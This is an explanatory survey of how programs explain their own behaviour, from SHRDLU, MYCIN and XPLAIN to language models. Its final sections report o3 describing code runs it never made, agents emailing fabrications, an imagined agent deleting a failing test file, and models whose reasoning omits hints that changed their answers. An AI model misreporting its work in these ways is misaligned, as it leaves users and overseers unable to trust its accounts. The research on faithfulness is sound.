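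This method takes little work and gives a faithful answer as long as the message matches the check. Like the event types in SHRDLU, the message depends on what the programmer typed. The message also gives no justification, since MAX can't explain what is wrong with resting things on a point.

A general "no" based on one failed attempt could also be wrong. When MAX later built a "steeple" of two green cubes and a pyramid, FIND_SPOT failed at first because the free area on the lower cube was too small. MAX cleared the cube and carried on. Perkins doesn't describe a test for distinguishing a temporary obstacle like this from a pointed top, which rules out every pyramid. A general "no" based on a temporary obstacle would have been wrong.

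MAX also uses its imaginary world to answer a question like the one Winograd wanted SHRDLU to answer, "How do you build stacks?" When asked how it would build a red, green and blue pile, MAX builds the pile in the imaginary world and reports twelve steps, each beginning "I would". This answer is a plan for one pile in one scene, not a general method.

### Going back in time

To answer questions about the past, MAX enters the imaginary world and undoes its own actions one at a time until it reaches the right moment. This is how it finds that the red cube had supported the green pyramid. SHRDLU gave the same answer, but it would have been right even if it had looked at the current scene instead.

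Perkins added a better test, perhaps without meaning to. The user asks how many things were on top of green cubes "at that time", and MAX correctly answers one, the red pyramid. For the current scene the answer would have been three, as MAX had said earlier in the dialogue, so it must have recovered the older scene.

MAX is also more careful than SHRDLU about events it can't find. When the user asks why it dropped superblock, it replies "I DON'T REMEMBER DOING THAT", which is true whether or not the event took place, whereas SHRDLU had said the event didn't exist.

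### Speed

Perkins printed the computing time for each answer. Building the stack took 0.9 seconds, and each of the seven "why" answers about it took 0.3 seconds or less. The first three questions about past scenes took longer, from 2.5 to 3.9 seconds each. A later one took more than 14 seconds because the user had told MAX to destroy two green cubes, and MAX had to bring them back in its imaginary world.

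According to Perkins, MAX ran about ten times as fast as the non-language part of SHRDLU on the same computer. This was partly because MAX was written in SAIL instead of LISP and Micro-PLANNER, and partly because it reads properties directly from arrays, whereas SHRDLU matches patterns against its database. The dialogue includes times only for MAX, so it doesn't show which questions sped up the most.

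### The wrong "that"

MAX has more reasons on record than SHRDLU, but its series of "why" answers is worse. This table follows the series through the printed Grapevine, using Perkins's question numbers:

| Question | Action whose reason MAX looked up | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 33. Why? | Grasping the green pyramid | To take it off the red cube |
| 34. Why did you clear off that cube? | Taking the pyramid off the red cube | To put the red cube on a green cube |
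| 35. Why did you do that? | Letting go of the pyramid | To move its hand to the red cube |
| 36. Why? | Moving its hand to the red cube | To grasp the red cube |
| 37. Why did you do that? | Grasping the red cube | To move the red cube to the stack |
| 38. Why did you do that? | Moving the red cube | To put the red cube on a green cube |
| 39. Why did you do that? | Putting the red cube on the green cube | Because the user asked |

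MAX's answer to question 35 doesn't match the English question. An English speaker would take "that" to mean putting the red cube on the green one, which MAX has just mentioned. The coded question instead told MAX to take the next action on the Grapevine, which was letting go of the pyramid. MAX gives a true reason for letting go, and the user then needs three more questions to get back to the goal that MAX had already named at question 34.

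SHRDLU's reason link leads from one event to another. A reason on the Grapevine is only a description stored next to the action it explains. These questions move forward in time rather than up a goal tree. In the last four rows this causes no problem, because the next action happens to be the one the previous reason describes.

Recording everything also makes the answers harder to read. MAX's answer to question 35, for example, is that it wanted to move its hand from location -422 -608 -460 to location -75 -450 -460. MAX's series also never mentions the stack as a goal, because the reason stored for the last step is the user's command.

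### Up for "why", down for "how"

Patrick Winston, who taught artificial intelligence at MIT, turned SHRDLU's method into a rule that students could remember. A program answers "why" by going up one step in the goal tree and "how" by going down one. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had used the same rule on its chains of reasoning. *Reasoning* (Winston, 2010), a recorded lecture, still opened with a block-stacking program that answers questions about its own behavior.

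The code that Winston and Horn (1992) published to go with their textbooks is short enough to follow by hand. It builds a goal tree of nodes, each with an action, a parent and a list of children. It makes nodes for five kinds of action: putting one block on another, getting rid of a block, making space, clearing a top and moving a block. Like SHRDLU, it does not record grasping.

Suppose brick B4 is on brick B1, a wedge called W7 is on brick B2, and the user tells the program to put B1 on B2. All four are the same width, so the wedge leaves no room on B2. The program builds this tree:

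- put B1 on B2
  - make space on B2 for B1
    - get rid of W7
      - put W7 on the table
        - move W7 to the table
  - clear the top of B1
    - get rid of B4
      - put B4 on the table
        - move B4 to the table
  - move B1 to B2

When asked why it got rid of W7, the program goes up one node and answers that it wanted to make space for B1 on B2. It made space to put B1 on B2, which it did "because you told me to".

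The published code has no function for answering "how" questions, but the tree contains the answers. The nodes one step below the top show that the program put B1 on B2 by making space, clearing off B1 and moving it. Each node lists its children, so a program wouldn't have to search for them, whereas SHRDLU presumably had to.

Winston and Horn also removed a source of error by no longer typing event types by hand, as Winograd had. In their code, a wrapper around each procedure copies the procedure's name and arguments into the node, so an action can't be recorded under the wrong name.

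The program still doesn't record when it performed each action, and its search for an action stops at the first match in the tree. If it had got rid of the same wedge twice for different reasons, as SHRDLU picked up the green pyramid twice, it would always explain the first occasion.

The second weakness is more serious because it leads to a false answer. The wrapper attaches a node to the tree only if the action succeeds. Suppose the user starts from the same scene but asks the program to put B3, which is twice as wide, on B2. The program gets rid of the wedge W7 to make space, finds that B3 still doesn't fit, and reports that there is no room. The wrapper therefore leaves the whole branch out of the tree. If the user asks why the program got rid of W7, it answers that it did not, although the wedge is now on the table.

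Winston and Horn's block mover moves the blocks as it runs and doesn't put them back after a failure. Going up the goal tree to answer a "why" question therefore works only if the tree includes everything the program did, even in failed attempts. SHRDLU avoided this problem by planning before it moved any blocks.

### Explanations for trainee firefighters

Around 2010, Maaike Harbers, Karel van den Bosch and John-Jules Meyer used goal trees to explain the actions of computer-controlled characters in training exercises. One application was fire-fighting, where a trainee works on a mission with virtual team-mates. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* (2010) starts from the premise that trainees learn more when they understand why these characters act as they do. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses its actions using its beliefs about its surroundings, its goals and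 the plans it has committed to.

When a virtual firefighter connects a hose, "to get water", "to put out the fire" and "to save the people inside" could all be true reasons, from different levels of the same goal tree. SHRDLU would give the lowest-level reason it remembered and leave the user to ask "why?" again for a higher one. A trainer who wants to give one useful answer has to know which level helps people most, and the goal tree doesn't contain that information.

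Beliefs can also explain actions, as the firefighter's belief that there is a fire does here. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues point out that an explanation taken straight from the agent's own reasoning requires no extra writing, but may not be a good one. Experiments with people are therefore needed to judge its quality.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed people and found evidence that explanations with a single factor, which some earlier work had used, are too short. Participants were especially likely to prefer explanations that included "valuings", meaning the agent's preferences. Each of SHRDLU's "why" answers gives a single goal and no preferences.

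### Why this and not that?

Winikoff's *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (2026) extends the method to questions about alternatives, which SHRDLU couldn't answer. Unlike SHRDLU's record, the tree in this work is one that the programmer writes in advance, and it includes the options that the agent doesn't take, with the conditions for each.

In Winikoff's example an agent wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from a kitchen, which requires a staff card, or better free coffee from Ann's office if she is in. It can also buy good coffee from a shop. Ann is out, so it fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen, although it has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card. Asked why it fetched its own card, the agent gives six reasons:

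- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

SHRDLU's rule would give only the goal above the action, which would be "to get a staff card" if the program remembered every goal. Winikoff's method omits this goal because a goal that offers a choice is less informative than the option the agent chose.

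If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the method keeps only two of the six reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The method drops the other four because they apply to both options or concern earlier decisions.

The same method could have explained SHRDLU's choice of a green cube over a pyramid if Winograd had written the alternatives into such a tree. SHRDLU tried the options in order, and Winikoff's trees have a separate type of node for ordered choices. The explanation would be roughly that a suitable green cube was available. It wouldn't mention a preference for cubes, because SHRDLU didn't have one.

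Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees and found that contrastive questions made the explanations significantly shorter. An experiment with people found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers led to more trust and a stronger sense of understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, so a complete goal tree may contain more than a listener can use.

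These experiments measured how people reacted to the explanations, so they can't show whether the explanations were faithful. The goals and conditions in an explanation are faithful if the agent really runs on the tree, but the preferences may not be. Where the order of the options doesn't matter, the method assumes that the agent prefers the option it took to any other that was available. The explanation would therefore include a preference even if the agent had picked at random.

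## MYCIN: an accurate trace that does not justify

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a medical program, in the 1970s. It asked a doctor about a patient with an infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible, and recommended drugs. The doctor could interrupt to ask WHY the program was asking for a piece of information or HOW it had reached a conclusion. MYCIN answered using the same up-and-down rule that Winston later taught with blocks, but its goals were things to find out rather than things to do.

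Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge was in if-then rules that came from specialists. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (one of the two groups a standard dye test sorts bacteria into), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of .8, where 1 means definite.

MYCIN worked backwards through these rules, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude something about an organism's identity. Rule 009 depends on the gram stain, so finding that out became a subgoal. MYCIN then tried any rules it had for the subgoal, asked the doctor, or did both. It kept a record called the history tree, which lists the questions it asked and the rules it tried for each goal. Part of one such tree looks like this:

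- Identity of the organism: question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded
  - Gram stain: question 11, no rules
  - Category of the organism: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital: question 15, no rules

The printed tree shows Rule 009 failing at its first clause, about the gram stain, which is probably a mistake. In the accompanying exchange, the organism is gram-negative but rod-shaped, so the rule should have failed at its second clause, which requires a round organism.

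### What WHY and HOW read from the tree

At question 15, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in the hospital. The doctor typed WHY twice and then HOW twice:

| The doctor types | Part of the tree MYCIN reads | MYCIN's answer, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | Up from question 15 to the organism's category, through Rule 037 | To find the category. The organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod, so if the infection came from outside the hospital, it is probably one of the Enterobacteriaceae (.8) |
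| WHY | Up from the category to the identity, through Rule 003 | To find the identity, by comparing the organism with the members of its category |
| HOW 1.3 | Down to the goal of finding out whether the organism needs oxygen | Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic |
| HOW 1.1 | Down to the gram stain | "You said so", at question 11 |

The numbers 1.3 and 1.1 refer to lines in MYCIN's first answer. Facultative bacteria can live with or without oxygen. MYCIN's chain of explanations ends at the bottom of the tree with "You said so," much as SHRDLU's ended at the top with "because you asked me to."

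MYCIN restated each WHY as a full question before answering it, so the doctor could see how the program had interpreted the word. This avoided most of the trouble that a bare "why?" had caused van Bergen. For longer questions, MYCIN used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and Winograd's procedure for finding the root of a word, which reduces "decision" to "decide", for example.

Unlike SHRDLU's event list, MYCIN's history tree included failures. When a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it named the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. MYCIN had never tried that rule because it required a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded this one as a rod. SHRDLU stored no comparable record about the green cube it left alone.

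A conclusion in MYCIN could also rest on several reasons, whereas a SHRDLU event has only one reason link. In one consultation, the doctor suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3. Three rules then raised the certainty to .47, .55 and .74, and MYCIN listed all three rules when the user asked how it had reached the conclusion.

In TEIRESIAS, the program in which Randall Davis developed WHY and HOW, users could get more or less detail by choosing how far up the tree each answer went. *Explanation* (1980), a draft book chapter, describes this feature. Typing WHY 4 covered about four-tenths of the distance to the top goal in one answer. The distance across a rule was −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a CF of 1 and added no distance, while a rule with a CF of .2 added about 15 times as much as one with a CF of .9. According to the chapter,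 the formula has no formal basis, since certainty factors aren't probabilities, and it ignores what the user already knows.

### Accuracy before polish

WHY began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work by members of the project, reports that Edward Shortliffe first added a RULE command, which displayed the current rule in LISP. The group then devised a way to translate rules into English so doctors could read them. Davis turned the command into WHY and added the history tree and HOW.

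MYCIN's designers made accuracy their first goal for its explanations, ahead of clarity and ease of use, because a programmer can't use an explanation to find faults that it hides. *Explanation* mentions the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behavior.

MYCIN ran a rule and then translated that same rule into English, using a template for each of about 60 basic functions. Nobody wrote a separate label for each rule, so the kind of mistake Winograd could have made with an event's type was much less likely. People still wrote the English for the basic functions, and it could be unclear. For example, "known, but not with certainty" meant a certainty factor of at least .2 and less than 1, so TEIRESIAS printed those limits as well.

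The trace had gaps. Much of the final choice of drugs happened in complicated LISP code that TEIRESIAS couldn't explain. Some rule authors had also ordered a rule's clauses so that MYCIN would pursue certain questions first, and the system had no record of which rules these were. Apart from these gaps, MYCIN's answers were faithful, because they reported the rules that had led to a question or a conclusion.

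### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and that April he wrote an essay about a single rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that the rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under seven. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

The rule became the main example in his 1983 critique of MYCIN, where the age is eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of that article, gives the reasoning behind it:

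1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug builds up in the child's growing bones, through a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth become discolored.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule connected the first step directly to the last. MYCIN could cite the rule exactly, but the program did not contain the steps in between. Asking WHY again didn't help, because MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule that used a piece of information and the goal that the rule served. The next answer was always about a higher goal and never gave a reason to believe the rule just cited.

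Davis knew about this limit. *Explanation* gives the example of a user who wants to know why a certain kind of bacterium found in a hospital patient is likely to be *Pseudomonas*. The answer is that some bacteria are very common in hospitals. MYCIN couldn't answer even this first question, though every program has to stop somewhere if the user keeps asking why.

The omission matters because a doctor who has only the rule can't weigh the harm to a child's teeth against a life-threatening infection. Clancey ran into this problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them.

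The experts didn't deliberately withhold the justifications for their rules. According to Clancey, physicians often can't say why the rules they follow are correct, or they take so long to give a reason that it clearly played no part in their thinking. Tetracycline affects growing bones the same way in every patient, so neither a physician nor a program has to work through the effect each time.

Adding all the steps to the rules would have created other problems. Any step can be broken down further, and an account of chelation soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Doctors also can't check many of the steps in a patient. For example, they often use the diagnosis to infer how an organism got into the body, so they can't use that fact to reach the diagnosis.

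Clancey instead left the rules as they were and wrote a separate program to explain them. It connected each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a stage in the usual course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defenses against infection.

Such a justification may be medically correct, but MYCIN didn't use it to reach the diagnosis. If Clancey had written a false one, every diagnosis would have stayed the same. Medical students, for example, used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited the explanation, but the sign is still useful.

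Clancey at first saw justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He later saw them as a record of why people had designed a model in a certain way, which others could question as circumstances changed.

MYCIN couldn't justify the order of its questions either. It tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, so it would ask about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543) only because someone had entered the alcoholism rule earlier. In other cases the order had a good reason, but MYCIN couldn't give it. Some rules check that a patient is over 17 before they check for alcoholism, which spares the doctor a pointless question about a child. Clancey called this kind of knowledge "strategy".

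### XPLAIN: a record of how the program came about

William Swartout, then at MIT, met the same problem in the Digitalis Advisor, a program that advised doctors on digitalis. This heart drug is hard to prescribe because the dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons. The program asked for the level of calcium in the patient's blood. If the user asked why, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. The answer described the program's goals accurately but didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis.

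Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, attributes this to how people write programs. The programmer knows why calcium matters and uses that knowledge to decide what the program should do, but only the decision goes into the code. Swartout compares this to baking from a recipe, which works even if the cook doesn't know what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the Digitalis Advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The calcium check came about like this:

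1. Swartout gave XPLAIN a "domain model" containing medical facts. One is that high calcium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. This can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Low potassium and too much digitalis have the same effect.
2. He also gave it "domain principles", which are general methods with blanks to fill in. One of them applies when a drug and some other condition can cause the same dangerous change. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that condition.
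3. XPLAIN started from the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into more specific goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It found the principle for this goal and searched the model for conditions that fit. High calcium and low potassium were among them.
4. It wrote a check for each condition into the new advisor and stored the facts that had matched.

When a user asks the new advisor why it needs the calcium level, XPLAIN looks up those facts. It explains that high calcium increases automaticity, as digitalis does, so the system reduces the dose if calcium is high. If it has already explained the potassium check, it shortens the answer and points out the similarity between the two checks.

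Unlike Clancey's added explanations, these justifications are connected to the program's behavior, because XPLAIN wouldn't have written the check if the fact about calcium had been missing from the model. The answer is therefore also a trace, but of how the program was written instead of how it ran. A false fact in the model would lead to a bad check and a medically false justification, though the justification would still give the real reason XPLAIN wrote the check. XPLAIN also can't explain why calcium affects the heart in this way, because the model doesn't include that information.

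Having to supply reasons exposed a mistake in the old advisor. It had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. The principle for combining several conditions required their effects to add up, and myxedema didn't fit. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the program should have adjusted for that instead.

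XPLAIN also left out steps that would only confuse a doctor. The old advisor's explanations had mixed medical reasoning with bookkeeping steps, such as removing myxedema from a list of "degradable conditions". In XPLAIN, the programmer could mark such steps as of interest only to programmers.

This required someone to write down the facts and principles in a form that XPLAIN could use, and deciding on that form was a major part of the work. Swartout had planned to write the record of the program's development by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He found that once the knowledge was written down, getting XPLAIN to write the program took relatively little extra effort.

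He rebuilt major parts of the Digitalis Advisor but didn't finish it. The new version couldn't judge whether the drug was helping, for example, or adjust the dose in response. XPLAIN also couldn't explain why a patient with two conditions should get two dose reductions, although that is partly a medical question. Programs already written in the usual way wouldn't benefit without a similar body of knowledge.

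Swartout was more willing than Davis to give up some accuracy for clarity. He suggested that XPLAIN could tell "white lies" by first describing an older, simpler version of a method. A new user might read that the advisor reduces the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium falls below a certain level, and learn only later that the reduction depends on how low the potassium is.

He also lists Winograd's 1971 program among those that produce explanations directly from their code or a trace of its execution. "To clean off the red cube" is a faithful answer of this kind, but SHRDLU's record doesn't include the reason a cube must be clear before the hand lifts it. Winograd required this because of the way the hand grips a block, but the theorem for grasping contains only the resulting step.

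### What users asked for and what persuaded them

The Stanford group surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable medical advice program, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. That finding doesn't show which kind of explanation physicians need.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the old Digitalis Advisor and say their questions aloud. He answered them himself and recorded the sessions. Some questions were about the program's methods, such as how it calculated a target level for the drug. Others asked for justification. One person wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. People were also confused by the program's own questions, for instance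 whether kidney function could be "stable" if it was abnormal. Of these, a trace can answer only the questions about methods. Swartout didn't analyze the recordings formally, so it's unclear how common each kind of question was.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared kinds of explanation directly. They asked 20 practicing auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation, which in MYCIN's terms would be:

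| Type | What it would explain in MYCIN |
|---|---|
| Trace | Which rules led to the conclusion |
| Justification | Why a rule is medically sound |
| Strategy | Why the program pursued its goals in a certain order |

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification was the type of explanation that most changed their attitudes toward the system. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something users care about, although the sample was small, with 20 people from one profession.

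Like Winikoff's experiment with people, this one measured how people reacted to explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Those are also the fields where users would find it hardest to notice that a convincing justification was false.

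## Language models asked to explain what they did

SHRDLU, MAX and MYCIN each had a routine, written by a programmer, that answered "why?" by reading a stored record. A large language model has no such routine. It is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply one small piece at a time. If a user asks why it gave a certain answer, the same process that produced the answer also produces the explanation.

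A language model could give a true report of what it did, because its input includes the conversation so far and it can draw on the activations (the numbers inside the network) that it computed for the earlier words. But nothing marks any of those numbers as the reason for the answer, as WHY marked the goal an event served in SHRDLU. The model can write whatever explanation its training has made likely, and its training text is full of reasons that people gave for their own actions.

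A person could learn how SHRDLU did something by reading its theorems. Nobody can learn this about a language model just by reading its billions of numbers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the model's explanations match what it did.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's account of how it did a simple sum with what had happened inside it. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens.

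To see the actual method, they built a more readable copy of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features had led to the answer. Two calculations had run side by side:

- A rough one combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gave a sum near 92.
- An exact one dealt only with the last digits. It used a feature that works like an entry in a memorized table, where 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

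The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found no step that carried a 1.

The model's explanation gives a correct way to get 95, and it is partly true, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it describes the method taught in school, which the model had not used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. They think it learned to add separately, because training shaped its method directly, with no explanation to copy. In SHRDLU, acting and explaining were connected, because the theorem that carried out a goal also stored the event.

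There is good evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

It is unclear how often such explanations are wrong. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published were successes. The readable copy only approximates the model. Other models may add differently. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a part of Llama 3.1 8B that adds using circular representations of numbers, a little like finding the month six months after August on a dial.

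The steps a model writes down sometimes match what it computed internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal features representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. Their method captures only a fraction of the network's activity, so it could have missed the calculation, but this is less likely given that it detected the intermediate step in the square root problem.

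### Code runs that never happened

In April 2025 the nonprofit research company Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model had described running code that it had not run. Futurism quotes Transluce's finding that o3 justified its made-up results when users questioned them. It claimed to have done the computation on an external MacBook Pro and copied the output into ChatGPT.

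Transluce suggested that missing memory was one of the causes. o3 worked through problems in text that users didn't see, and this text was no longer part of its input by the next turn. When a user then asked how it had found an answer, the model could no longer look up the steps it had taken.

SHRDLU searched its list of events for the one it was asked to explain, and when it found none, it replied that it couldn't explain a non-existent event. o3 had no such list to search. If a user asks about code they assume the model ran, a reply that describes running it is a natural continuation, whether or not the model ran any code.

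SHRDLU could also report events that never happened, such as picking up a block that was already in its hand. But that mistake would come from a missing check in one theorem, and a programmer could add the check. There is no such line of code to correct for the MacBook story, which presumably came from the many accounts people have written of running code on their own laptops.

This kind of error is easier to catch than the one about addition, because nobody has to look inside the network. A model can run code only by sending a request to other software, and that software can keep a list of the requests.

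### What an agent's log records

Many language models now work as agents that run commands, edit files, search the web and send email by calling other programs, known as tools. The software that passes on these calls can save each one. Willison (2025) released a program that turns saved transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into web pages. Willison says that what the agent did is easier to understand from these pages than from Claude Code itself.

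A log of tool calls has much in common with SHRDLU's event list:

| | SHRDLU's event | Typical entry in a tool-call log |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A type and the objects involved | The name of the tool and the exact input |
| When | Start and end on a clock that counts motions | The position in the sequence, usually with a time |
| Result | None, because SHRDLU stored the event while planning | Whatever the tool sent back, including errors |
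| Why | A link to the goal that the action served | No separate entry |

The log is better on the third row because it normally includes the error message when a command fails. SHRDLU would have recorded a pyramid as safely on the table even if a real arm had dropped it.

Agents often write a sentence or two before they act, and a transcript may keep these sentences, but they may not give the real reason for the action. Suppose an agent fixing a program that fails its tests writes that a test file is out of date, then deletes the file. The log shows the order of these events, but not whether the first led to the second. The agent might have deleted the file anyway, perhaps because its tests kept failing. SHRDLU's reason link, by contrast, pointed to a goal without which the hand would not have moved.

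A log also can't show whether what an agent wrote was true. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A log would show that the agents tried to send these emails, but not why an email contained a false claim. AI Digest leaves open whether some of the claims were lies.

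To find out whether the agent in the example deleted the file because it was out of date, someone could rerun the task with an up-to-date file and see whether the agent still deleted it. Researchers have tested language models' explanations in the same way, though mostly on exam questions, which are much easier to repeat than a long task.

### Stockings and hints

Psychologists had already asked people to explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

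Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what led to their own choices, so they work out a reason from general ideas about why people choose things. In several experiments, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. These reasons are sometimes right, when the real cause is one anybody would think of.

The account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, since an outsider would have guessed the same method. This similarity between people's reports and language models' reports doesn't show that both arrive at them in the same way.

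Many language models now write out a "chain of thought", a passage of reasoning, before they answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use such reasoning also treat it as a way to understand the model. The corresponding test for language models is to plant a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether it appears in the reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

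Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The models switched in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied openly on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and larger models did not do consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

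| What the hint said | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. Young also used a second method, which searched for words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. On the same cases, it gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. The results probably differed because many passages mentioned the professor but then gave other grounds for the answer, and a word search would count those as acknowledgments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main test and 39% in Chen's, but neither figure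 is a general measure of the model's honesty. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests.

But even the more favorable figures leave many cases in which something changed the answer and the reasoning gave no sign of it.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for hint-related words. Of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, 55.4% had these words only in the reasoning and 32.4% had them in both. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning passages but in none of its 819 answers.

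The word search is crude because it counts words such as "source" and "consistent", which can easily turn up by chance in a long passage of reasoning. The questions also asked the models to pick an option, not to say what had influenced them, so an answer that leaves out the professor is often just short. It is misleading if it presents other grounds as the whole reason.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, though at lower rates. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks at illogical shortcuts in solutions to ordinary problems. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was shown its own solutions in a new conversation, it picked out an illogical step in all 13 that a person had confirmed contained one. But it also found fault with 40 of the 56 other solutions, so its success with the 13 is weak evidence that it could have pointed out the shortcuts when it wrote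 them.

### When the reasoning does the work

The rest of a model's reasoning may be true even if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Any short text about a huge computation has to leave things out, as SHRDLU's answers left out about half the goals between the stack and the pyramid.

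In experiments on three small models, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint. They also had each model answer the same question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one would mention the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in data tags or marked with black squares.

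The argument is a good reason to be careful with the word "unfaithful", but it helps the user less than it seems to, because a user normally gets one explanation, not 16. Omitting the hint is also more serious than what SHRDLU did. SHRDLU left out intermediate steps but named the goal they served, whereas the hint is what changed the model's answer. The rest of the reasoning, however much it contributed, would not help a user who asked "why A rather than B?"

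METR, an organization that tests AI models, makes a stronger case for written reasoning. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect them in the text. The researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that the models couldn't solve, and wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to work out. One was an email about a brainteaser, with a note to add 4 to its solution.

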